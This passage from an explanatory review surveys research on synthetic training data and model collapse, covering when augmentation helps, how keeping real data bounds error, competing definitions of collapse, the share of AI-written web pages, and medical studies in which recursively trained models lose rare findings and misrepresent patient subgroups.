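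A developer could instead collect real examples of whatever the generator misses. According to the theory, this works only if the collection starts almost exactly at the generator's cut-off. If the generator stops at item k and the new data starts at item 2k, the items in between are still missing and the error levels off as before. In practice, the cut-off may be hard to find.

### What the experiments assume

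The founding studies mostly examine chains that keep little or no original data. The theorems in the Nature paper assume that each model learns only from the output of the model before it. *Author Correction* (2025), which corrects one of the paper's formulas, makes this assumption clear. The language experiments kept either none of the original text or a tenth of it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objects that the early studies largely assume that new data replaces old data, when in reality data is more likely to accumulate. This objection applies less to the work of Alemohammad and colleagues, who kept their real face images.

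The studies also assume that nobody checks the generated examples for accuracy. Beam search, top-p sampling and low values of λ all select outputs that a model rates as likely, which may still be wrong. DeepSeek, by contrast, compared answers with known solutions. Shumailov and colleagues made this condition more explicit when they revised their paper. Their 2023 abstract attributed irreversible defects to the use of generated content, and the Nature version added the word "indiscriminate" before "use".

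Shumailov and colleagues worry most about the web, where developers may be unable to meet either condition. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several older generators in LAION-5B, a large public image collection that developers use to train new generators. If developers cannot tell generated material from human work, they cannot control how much of each they use. Companies that collected web data before chatbots became common would then have a lasting advantage. Shumailov and colleagues propose that developers share information about what their models have produced. They add that losing rare cases would be unfair as well as inaccurate, since those cases often concern marginalised groups.

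Limiting the damage is also easier than avoiding it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up to the work on image generators, distinguishes two outcomes for a chain of models: the error levels off, or later models are at least as good as the first. Studies had achieved the first outcome by keeping real data. As of August 2024, the paper reports, no one had achieved the second without outside information, such as a verifier's judgement of which examples to keep.

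## The case that it depends on what the generator knows

Kulynych and colleagues argue that synthetic data can fill a gap in a training set only if the generator has learned about the missing cases from another source. This would help explain why results differ so much, since the term "synthetic data" covers the output of generators that have learned very different things.

### What counts as success

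Suppose Hospital A develops a classifier that Hospital B will use. Hospital A has a base dataset, drawn from a distribution P of its own patients. Hospital B's patients, the target population, follow a distribution Q. Kulynych and colleagues write L_Q(θ) for the error on Q of a model with parameters θ, such as its average error on randomly chosen patients. Hospital A trains one model on its base data and another on the base data plus synthetic data. Augmentation succeeds if

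L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base).

This definition doesn't depend on how realistic the synthetic images look or how well the model does on Hospital A's own patients. If P and Q differ, an improvement at Hospital A may disappear or even reverse at Hospital B.

In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator learns only from the base dataset. In external augmentation, it also draws on outside information, such as another hospital's records, a model pretrained on a large collection, or expert knowledge of what causes what. If Hospital A's dataset includes no children, a bootstrapped generator doesn't have any examples of how pneumonia looks in a child, but a generator pretrained on children's X-rays does. The outside information also has to be relevant, since even a million more X-rays of adults would not fill this gap.

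Kulynych and colleagues give two examples of successful augmentation, both of which use external sources. In one, by Ktena and colleagues, the generators learned partly from unlabelled medical images from the place where doctors would use the classifier. In the other, researchers at OpenAI worked on image generators, which often ignore parts of a prompt because images on the web tend to have short, careless captions. They had a captioning model write detailed captions, and image generators trained on those followed prompts better. The captioning model had learned from carefully chosen examples of detailed description, which the web captions lacked.

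However, a generator may not be the best way to use an outside source. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) cites two studies in which real images retrieved from a generator's pretraining collection were at least as useful as its synthetic images.

### The information argument

Information theory offers a precise reason why bootstrapping cannot fill such gaps. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to models that train on generated data. The argument uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the facts about the target population, D the base dataset, G the generator and Y the synthetic data. If the generator learns about X only through D, they form a chain:

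X → D → G → Y.

Each step depends only on the one before it and on chance. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D).

The proof splits the information in D and Y together in two ways:

I(X; D, Y) = I(X; D) + I(X; Y | D) = I(X; Y) + I(X; D | Y).

The term I(X; Y | D) is the information about X that Y adds beyond D, and it is zero because the synthetic data adds only chance variation to D. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) cannot exceed I(X; D). The first equality also shows that the real and synthetic data together contain no more information about the target than the real data alone.

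For example, suppose Hospital A trains a generator on X-rays of adults and does not know whether pneumonia looks different in children. The adult X-rays would be the same either way, and so would the generator, so even a billion generated images could not reveal the answer.

If training also uses an external signal E, the limit rises to

I(X; D, E) = I(X; D) + I(X; E | D).

Li and colleagues call a training process "information-open" when the second term is positive. E could be a pretrained model or a verifier, such as DeepSeek's check of answers against known solutions, but it can't be determined entirely by the model being trained. Li and colleagues describe a model judge that had to infer its own grading criteria and then trained on its own earlier verdicts. The judge accepted fewer answers in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

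### What the argument leaves open

The inequality limits how much information the data contains, but a student rarely uses all of it. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) asks why training on a generator's output would ever be better than training on the original data. One possible answer is that records with many variables often differ in only a few underlying ways. A generator that learns these patterns may produce realistic cases even where real records are sparse.

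A simple form of smoothing shows how this can help. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the rate of a disease among patients in their fifties, and the true rate is 30%. With 20 such patients, its estimate is typically off by about 10 percentage points. The hospital also has 20 patients in their forties, whose true rate is 25%, and 20 in their sixties, whose true rate is 37%. Averaging the three groups reduces the typical error to about 6 points, without any new patients. A generator that learns a smooth relationship between age and disease can give its student a similar benefit.

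*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* describes this as trading variance for bias, and the added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. If the true rate in both neighbouring groups were 10%, averaging would increase the typical error to about 14 points. Smoothing helps patients who resemble others in the data but can harm those who don't.

The assumption that people of similar ages have similar rates comes from the hospital, not from its records. Image generators also have assumptions about images built into their design. Kua and Song note that they cannot separate the effect of these assumptions from that of repeating the training data in a new form.

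As a student relies more on synthetic data, chance features of the few real examples affect it less, but the generator's errors affect it more. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, therefore predict that error on new cases first falls and then rises as synthetic data is added. They found this pattern on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. In their simplest model, a form of regression, the best number of synthetic examples grows roughly as the number of real examples raised to a power between 0.75 and 0.78. With 16 times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data is therefore only eight or nine times as large.

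The inequality also ignores limits on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess are short and determine which moves are best, so by the usual measures AlphaZero's games added no information. But nobody has the computing power to work out the best moves directly from the rules. Playing the games put some information about the best moves into a form that a neural network could learn.

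Computation does not always produce something useful. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 on-or-off cells after a simple rule had been applied 48 times. The models learned the pattern from one rule almost at once. They learned nothing from a second rule, whose results they could not distinguish from random, and kept improving on a third as they trained.

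More computation would not help the hospital that has no data on children, because X-rays of adults do not determine how a disease looks in a child. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the best move in every position.

### How much bootstrapping helps

Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, tested bootstrapped augmentation on health records. They drew samples of 20 to 50,000 records from each of 13 large datasets and trained four kinds of generator on each sample. They trained classifiers on the real and synthetic records together and tested them on a held-out 30% of each large dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

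Synthetic records often raised the AUC for small samples, in some cases by more than 0.1. The benefit was noticeable only up to about 650 records for insurance claims, and up to about 3,000 for reports of bad reactions to drugs, which have more varied categories. In larger samples, synthetic records made little difference or lowered the AUC.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on seven small clinical datasets of 92 to 700 records. Adding synthetic records raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.77, while adding the same number of randomly repeated real records raised it only to 0.70. The median relative gain from synthetic data was 8.5%. The average was higher, at 15.55%, because the AUC for the smallest dataset rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

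The gains on the seven small datasets are probably overstated. The researchers tried four generators and many amounts of synthetic data, then reported the combination with the best AUC on the test records. They divided each dataset into five parts and tested on one part at a time, so the smallest dataset had only about 18 patients in each test. Some combinations would do well by luck. The researchers tested repeated records at only one amount per dataset, the amount that had worked best for the generator, so repeated records had less chance of a lucky result.

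It is also unclear why the method helped. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied training data, but by their own measure the generated records added no variety in two of the seven datasets, and AUC still rose by 8.5% and 20% in those two.

Kua and Song tested bootstrapped augmentation on six image datasets, using four types of generator and four types of classifier. Weak classifiers gained the most. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding eight generated images for every real one raised the weakest classifier's accuracy from 42% to as much as 66%. The strongest classifier's accuracy rose from 76.7% to at most 77.1%. A classifier's error can fall only to the lowest level possible for its type, so a strong one has little room to improve. Ordinary changes to real images, such as shifting or flipping them, achieved most of the largest gains with the same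 amount of training.

On a set of skin images, training with one generator's output raised one classifier's accuracy from 78.4% to 82.8% but lowered another's from 77.6% to 75.7%. The effect therefore depends on the classifier being trained as well as on what the generator knows. Two-thirds of the test images belonged to one class, so these figures are a poor measure of accuracy on rare conditions.

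A shortage of data also makes the generator worse. Kua and Song compared classifiers' error rates on real and generated images, since a large gap shows that the two kinds of image differ. For one generator, the largest gap on CIFAR-100 was 17 percentage points with all the training images and 50 points with a fifth of them. The generator's shorter training may explain part of the increase.

Kua and Song, like Liu and colleagues, tested their classifiers on the same kind of cases they had trained on. Their results are evidence that smoothing helps, but they do not show that bootstrapping helps people missing from the base data. Kulynych and colleagues cite work in which bootstrapping was at most modestly better than repeating rare records or interpolating between them.

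### Too few real cases to check

Finding out whether augmentation has reduced L_Q requires testing both models on labelled cases from the target population. If Hospital A had plenty of those cases, it could train on them and would need a generator less. The shortage that motivates augmentation therefore also makes its benefit hard to check. Tests on Hospital A's own patients measure error on P, which may be a poor guide to error on Q. Kulynych and colleagues point out that any other remedy for missing groups has the same problem.

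Testing requires fewer cases than training, so a few hundred real cases may be too few to train a good classifier but enough to compare two. With 300 cases, a hospital can measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 4.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is usually enough to detect a large improvement, but not one of a point or two. If the hospital also uses those cases to choose the generator or the amount of synthetic data, it will overestimate the benefit, as Liu and colleagues probably did.

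Checking synthetic data against real cases is harder for rare conditions. One dataset had 7 cases of pneumomediastinum among 68,000 X-rays. At that rate, a hospital would need almost three million X-rays to find 300 cases. Checking is harder still when researchers use synthetic patients to estimate a drug's average effect, because nobody knows the true value. They therefore need special estimators that combine real and generated data.

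### Caricatures of minority groups

Even an external generator may have learned about a group only from what others say about it. Kulynych and colleagues warn that augmentation may produce "caricatures" of minority groups. They cite *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 people who develop generative AI and 10 experts on its responsible use. One developer said that models learn mostly from text about marginalised groups rather than by them, so text that a model writes as a member of such a group "almost feels like a caricature".

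One of the experts made the same point, and many of the developers said that synthetic data failed to depict smaller groups accurately. These interviews are weak evidence about medical images, because they record impressions and most of the developers worked with text. But one developer in medical imaging found it hard to confirm that generated images showed the right condition, especially when the signs were subtle, and asked a doctor to help. Kapania and colleagues treat the question as unsettled, since some of their interviewees thought that models could represent smaller groups.

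Proponents can reply that a generator trained on real scans of a group does not depend on how others describe its members. They can add that crude examples may be useful, as many of the faulty ones in Self-Instruct probably were, and that the alternative may be no examples at all. Whether these replies hold in a given case depends on how well the finished model performs on real members of the group. Few of the developers checked their synthetic data systematically. Most looked through some examples, and a caricature may pass that check because it matches what the reviewer expects.

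## Whether models degrade when real data is kept

Most early studies of model collapse used replacement, in which each generation's synthetic data takes the place of all earlier data. In practice, the old data usually remains available, so researchers have compared replacement with two set-ups that keep it. In accumulation, developers add the synthetic data to what they already have and train on everything. Under a fixed budget, data also accumulates, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size, because computing power may not grow as fast as the data.

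### Why old data limits the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, makes the simplest comparison, using linear regression. Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of d inputs, x, by giving each input a weight. Each real label is x·w* plus random noise with variance σ², where w* is the list of true weights. A first model estimates w* from T real examples. It then relabels the same T examples, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

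Under replacement, each model's weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new random error. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After n generations, the error is n times the first model's error of σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Under accumulation, the nth model learns from n batches of labels. The previous model's weights are already the best fit to the n − 1 older batches, so only the newest batch pulls the estimate away from them. That batch is 1/n of the data, which divides its random error by n and the squared error by n². After n generations the total, in units, is

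1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 units under replacement and 1.55 under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a version of replacement in which the all-synthetic dataset grows just as fast. In that version, the error rises slowly but still without limit.

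| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Synthetic data never helps in this example. The first model, trained only on real labels, is better than every later one. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to about a tenth of a unit, if T is much larger than d.

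The bell curve that narrows under replacement behaves in a similar way. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that if each generation adds n samples to the earlier ones, the expected variance settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times the original. With 100 samples per generation, 98% of the variance survives indefinitely. Under replacement, the median chain had 36% left after 100 generations. The centre of the curve also stops drifting, and for large n its expected squared error levels off at about π²/6 times the first model's, as in the regression.

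Keeping the original data also protects rare categories from disappearing by chance. In the earlier example of pneumomediastinum, the seven real images stay in the training set when data accumulates, so the count cannot reach zero. If the generator learns proportions perfectly, the finding's share of the data typically drifts by about 30% from its original value and then settles. With a fixed budget, a model's sample may contain no cases, but a later sample can include them again.

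### Experiments with language and image models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier stories or was added to them. The table gives the models' loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

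| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. It reached 9.85 when the researchers made the models favour likely words more strongly. Even with that setting, accumulating the data instead of replacing it held the loss at 1.75 after four generations.

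The improvement under accumulation is weaker evidence for synthetic data than it seems, because models with more data also trained for longer. In a run with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but training the first model for three passes over the same stories instead of one gave a loss of 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also written the "real" data, a collection called TinyStories. The experiments therefore test whether a chain of models preserves its starting data, which was much simpler than web text.

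Image generators did less well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, the error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but rarely had glasses or accessories. The researchers also mention an earlier experiment on a much smaller dataset, in which an image generator deteriorated quickly despite accumulation, but this seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as all the data collected so far.

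Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to larger language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and answers. Loss rose under replacement but not under accumulation.

They then tried a fixed budget in five settings, including this fine-tuning and training on TinyStories. The error was between those of the other two regimes and usually levelled off. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of a typical training sample is original data. Because the sample stays the same size, each model has less real data to learn from than it would under full accumulation.

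In another experiment, Kazdan and colleagues mixed real and synthetic examples in different amounts and found that both the number and the share of real examples affected the loss. Adding about a thousand synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but adding synthetic examples to larger sets of real ones almost always did harm. In those cases, a purely real dataset could be more useful than a mixed one with ten times as many real examples.

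The generator had learned from HelpSteer2, so the benefit for small datasets may have come from information in examples that the student never received. This would be what Kulynych and colleagues call external augmentation. A developer whose generator has learned only from the same thousand examples might gain less.

### Errors that do not average out

In the regression, each model's labels are right on average, apart from errors it inherited. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, examined what happens when the synthetic labels are consistently wrong. They trained one model on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, with no chain of generations. If n is the total number of examples and p is the synthetic share, the error on real cases is roughly

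σ²d/n + p²c²,

when n is much larger than d. Here c² measures the mismatch between the synthetic labelling rule and the real one. Collecting more data of the same mixture shrinks only the first term. Unless the synthetic share falls towards zero, the error stops improving at p²c².

According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect, and *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1%. Any fixed share produces a floor, so neither figure is a threshold. But the floor depends on the square of the share, so it may be very low. If σ² and c² both equal 1, 10% synthetic data produces a floor of 0.01, an error that real data alone would reach with about 100 examples per input. With 1%, the floor is 0.0001, which would take about 10,000 real examples per input. A small share of synthetic data therefore matters mainly to developers with a great deal of data.

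Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated that as the dataset grows, the best weight for synthetic examples approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. Weighting also requires knowing which examples are synthetic.

The paper's experiments agree only partly with the theory. Small networks trained on handwritten digits levelled off as predicted. A GPT-2 model trained on generated children's stories improved more slowly when the mixture contained more of another model's output, but Dohmatob and colleagues inferred the eventual plateau from their theory rather than observing it.

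This result is compatible with the π²/6 bound. Under accumulation, the regression error levels off at 1.64 units as synthetic batches are added, so extra data stops helping there too. In the regression of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a larger T lowers this plateau towards zero by making every generator more accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues instead hold the mismatch fixed while the dataset grows, which suits a generator with an error that more data will not correct.

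Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, worked out conditions under which accumulation is safe for a much wider class of generators. Each model in their analysis is the maximum likelihood fit to all the data so far, real and synthetic alike. They proved that if n, the number of samples per generation, grows slightly with the length of the chain, the last model's parameters are, with high probability, within

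C √(log(4d/δ) / n)

of the true ones. Here d is the number of parameters, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and C is a constant that does not depend on the number of generations. The bound holds even as the real share of the data approaches zero, and more samples bring the model closer to the truth. The proof relies on the same series as the regression, since the tth batch moves the estimate by only about 1/t as much as the first.

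The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters must produce only a small change in the model's output. Barzilai and Shamir built an artificial family of models that violates it. The real data lies between 0 and 1, and the first model fits it almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. If its samples include one such value, the second model fits best by placing a tall, narrow spike there that holds a substantial part of its probability. The model then collapses in one step, even though the original data is still in the training set. The chance of this does not shrink as n grows.

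Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, and they doubt that a similar failure could occur in a smooth model. But their theorem also assumes that the model can represent the real distribution exactly and that each generation samples from it faithfully. Developers often break the second assumption on purpose, for example by excluding unlikely words.

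### A steady supply of fresh data

In these proofs, accumulation means keeping one original batch of real data and adding synthetic data to it. But people also keep producing new text and images. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators when a fixed share α of each generation's training data is new real data and the latest model generates the rest. The examples are not labeled as real or synthetic.

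A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps, and each generation learns those steps imperfectly. When these errors are small, an error made m generations ago contributes to the current distance from the real distribution with a weight of about (1 − α)²ᵐ, where α is the share of fresh real data in each generation's training set. After ten generations, an error keeps about 12% of its original weight with 10% fresh data and about a millionth with 50%. If every generation added one unit of error, the total would level off at about 5.3 units with 10% fresh data, 1.3 with 50% and 1.01 with 90%, apart from constant factors.

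Simulations followed this pattern. After twenty generations, clusters of points had spread out and blurred with 10% fresh data, spread moderately with 50%, and remained stable with 90%.

In a follow-up, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) found that some drift occurs even if every model learns perfectly. Developers stop the noise-removing process slightly early because its last steps are numerically unstable, so a trace of noise stays in each image. The next model learns that noise as part of the data and adds its own. If a share α of each model's training data is fresh, the chain converges to a mixture in which a share α of the images has had noise added once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. With 10% fresh data, images have had noise added ten times on average, and fine detail suffers much more than broad structure.

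As a remedy, Khelifa and colleagues propose leaving less noise in each new generation. If the noise falls towards zero, the errors eventually stop compounding, without any change to the data.

Barzilai and Shamir found that training on real and synthetic data alike can recover the true distribution, while Khelifa and colleagues found that it settles some distance away. The results differ because the errors are of different kinds. Sampling errors are random, so they average out with more data. Leftover noise pushes every generation in the same direction, and the next model only reproduces it more faithfully when trained on a larger dataset.

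Other theoretical work finds that a constant share of real data can be enough. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, proved that such a share ensures convergence for transformers, the networks behind most language models, when they learn from examples in their input. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, found that without one, errors grow exponentially, much faster than in the regression.

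Most of this theory covers a single line of models, but the web contains output from many companies' models. Mixing their output can help if the models have different gaps. The rare category that had a 37% chance of being absent from one sample of 1,000 has a 14% chance of being absent from both of two independent samples of that size. Models trained on the same web pages are not independent, so they may well have the same gaps.

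### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three are based on error on real data: a severe rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. In a fourth, additional data no longer reduces error at the usual rate. The other four describe changes in the distribution of generated data: its variance shrinks to zero, major categories vanish or merge, rare cases vanish, or things appear that never occur in reality.

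Whether keeping real data prevents collapse depends on which of these a researcher means.

| Meaning of collapse | Replacement | Original data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes, in regression and for bell curves | No, in either |
| Error rises at all | Yes | Yes in regression, no in the TinyStories models |
| More data stops reducing error | Yes | Yes in regression |
| Variance shrinks to zero | Yes, for bell curves | No, for bell curves |
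| Rare features disappear | Yes | Partly, in generated faces |

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. In the experiment where Alemohammad and colleagues kept their real photographs of faces, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any such rise as collapse and concluded that real data only delays it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they concluded from the plateau that accumulating data avoids collapse. The doubling may matter more to a developer than whether it is called collapse.

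*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that model collapse should be defined for a single chain of models, because developers will only ever train one. An average over many chains can hide a collapse, as it did in the bell curve example.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error for large models trained on the web. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but cannot say how many or how fast. Several of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive?*, so these three papers are not independent assessments. However, Barzilai and Shamir reached a similar conclusion about smooth models using a more general argument.

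### Which regime the web resembles

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector of AI writing on almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*.

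The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false alarms. Pew Research Center also compared two versions of the detector, which agreed on 96% of pages. Much of that agreement could arise by chance because most pages are unflagged. A measure that corrects for this gave 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overall percentages from the two versions were close, so the estimate is more informative about the web as a whole than about any particular page.

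These figures rule out replacement as a description of the web, since old pages are still there and about two-thirds of the newer dated pages show no clear signs of AI writing. Accumulation with a continuing supply of fresh human text is a much closer match. A developer who trained only on the newer dated pages would have a fresh share of about 65%. At that share, under the diffusion analysis, an error would keep about 12% of its weight after one generation and 1.5% after two. These estimates are rough, because language models may behave differently from diffusion models and the share of pages may differ from the share of words.

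The mixture of real and synthetic data is also changing. Signs of AI writing appeared on 5.5% of .com pages in the first half of 2025 and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that some of the proofs that accumulation is safe require the volume of synthetic data to grow no faster than linearly, and nobody knows whether it will stay within that limit.

Developers choose what a model trains on. They discard many web pages and add synthetic text that they generate themselves, so the share of synthetic text in a model's training data can be much higher or lower than the share on the web.

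## What is lost first: rare cases, minority groups and facts

A model's average score can stay high while the model gets worse at rare but important cases. A classifier that never detects a finding present in 1% of X-rays can still be right about the other 99%. Most results on accumulated data concern average error, so they don't show which cases a model stops getting right.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if hospitals trained new models on records that older models had written. Each chain of models began with one trained on real data. Its output became the only training data for the next model, and this continued for four generations. Every new model started from the same pretrained network, not from its predecessor, so any decline came from the data rather than longer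 training.

### Clinical notes

In the largest text experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 216,307 radiology reports. By the fourth generation, the number of different words in its reports had fallen from 12,078 to about 200, and 95% of the reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the researchers checked. The reports still mentioned common findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

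Chance alone cannot explain the loss of rare findings. Suresh and colleagues' bound implies that a term that appears in even 100 reports is almost certain to survive four rounds of random sampling. But the researchers' settings raised the probability of words that were already likely and limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens, so rare findings had less chance of appearing in each generation. A hospital that used other settings might lose them more slowly.

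A second experiment used 790 notes from several medical specialties. The type-token ratio in the table is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a common measure of variety.

| Notes | Different words | Type-token ratio | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 18,970 | 0.042 | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 0.070 | 464 | 81 |
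| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 0.040 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 0.026 | 303 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 0.020 | 222 | 787 |

After one generation, the vocabulary was almost as large as before and the type-token ratio had risen, but 29% of the medical terms were gone. Part of that drop is due to there being less text, since the figures imply about 450,000 words of real notes and 260,000 words of generated ones. But later generations produced at least as much text as the first, and medical terms continued to disappear.

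Vocabulary size was even more misleading in an experiment with 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The number of different words more than tripled, but most of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and terms for the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. The researchers had set the model to avoid repeating itself, which may have encouraged it to produce unrelated words.

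He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit discharge summaries until they were fit for use. The physicians edited 25 patients' summaries from each of four model generations, without knowing which generation had produced each one. In this experiment the first generation had learned from real summaries, yet the physicians changed 56.8% of its text. They changed 65.4% of the second generation's text and an average of 87.6% of the third's and fourth's.

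The researchers conclude that the summaries became clinically useless after two rounds of training on synthetic text. But even the best version needed so much rewriting that it was of limited use to begin with. They also argue that busy doctors would overlook the errors, but the study could not test this because the physicians were told to correct every summary.

### X-ray reports that miss disease

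Access to real images did not prevent the decline. He et al. trained R2GenGPT, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, on the same 9,781 real X-rays in every generation, paired with reports written by the previous model. By the fourth generation, the model used only 94 different words, and distinct reports had fallen from 96.2% of the total to 0.9%. The average length of the reports hardly changed.

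The model initially detected an average of 80% of cases of five serious findings, but by the fourth generation it detected 8%. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), detection fell from 83% to almost zero. False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings for a patient who had a serious one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These figures are probably shares of all reports, because by the fourth generation the model classed 95% of X-rays as normal. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the model got worse mainly by omitting real findings.

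Training changed only the parts of R2GenGPT that process the image and pass it to the language model, Llama 2. Llama 2 itself did not change, so it still had its full vocabulary, but the retrained parts no longer led it to use most of those words.

Some of the study's figures conflict:

- The text gives a 70% fall in an overall safety score, while a caption gives a fall from 0.843 to 0.381, or 55%. The caption is probably right. The score averages three components, and the stable rate of invented findings would by itself keep it from falling by 70%.
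- The first model classed 40.1% of X-rays as normal according to the text and 60% according to a caption. The two figures add up to about 100%, so one of them may be the share it classed as abnormal.
- Detection of pneumothorax fell from 82% to 30% by one measure, while by another the model reported it in 95.2% of all X-rays, up from 34.2%. The model cannot have found a collapsed lung in 95% of X-rays and also classed 95% as normal. The second measure may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax", which are common in normal reports.

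The loss of detail is large enough to survive these errors, but the exact percentages are less reliable than they look.

### Which patients disappear

He and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,534 small chest X-rays. Enlarged hearts and effusions each appeared in more than half of the originals and stayed about as common over four generations, but pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much rarer.

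The apparent mix of patients also changed. Men made up 53% of the real patients and 70% of the generated ones by the fourth generation, and ages narrowed towards about 60. With 5,534 images per generation, random sampling would typically move the share of men by only one or two percentage points over the whole chain, so the generator must have produced male-looking images disproportionately often. However, the age and sex of generated patients can only be estimated from the images, so some of the shift could come from estimation errors as the images became less clear.

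The researchers then trained one classifier on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, and tested both on 500 real X-rays. The classifier trained on synthetic X-rays did worse on most conditions, with an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both fractures and pleural effusion.

Adding 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones improved results for some conditions and worsened them for others. A finding present in 3% of patients would appear in only 15 of the 500 test X-rays, so small changes are hard to detect. The generator also took no description of the patient, so the researchers could not use it to make more images of a particular disease. Groups that report successful augmentation have done this.

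Synthetic health records can misrepresent groups after just one round of training and generation. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three generators on intensive-care records and divided patients into about 80 subgroups by age, race, sex and survival. Depending on the generator, between 21 and 25 subgroups were highly underrepresented, meaning that their share of the generated records was less than 80% of their real share. Most patients in the real data were white, yet one generator produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women.

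Some subgroups would fall below the threshold by chance. A perfect generator that produces 20 patients of a certain kind on average will produce fewer than 16 about one time in six.

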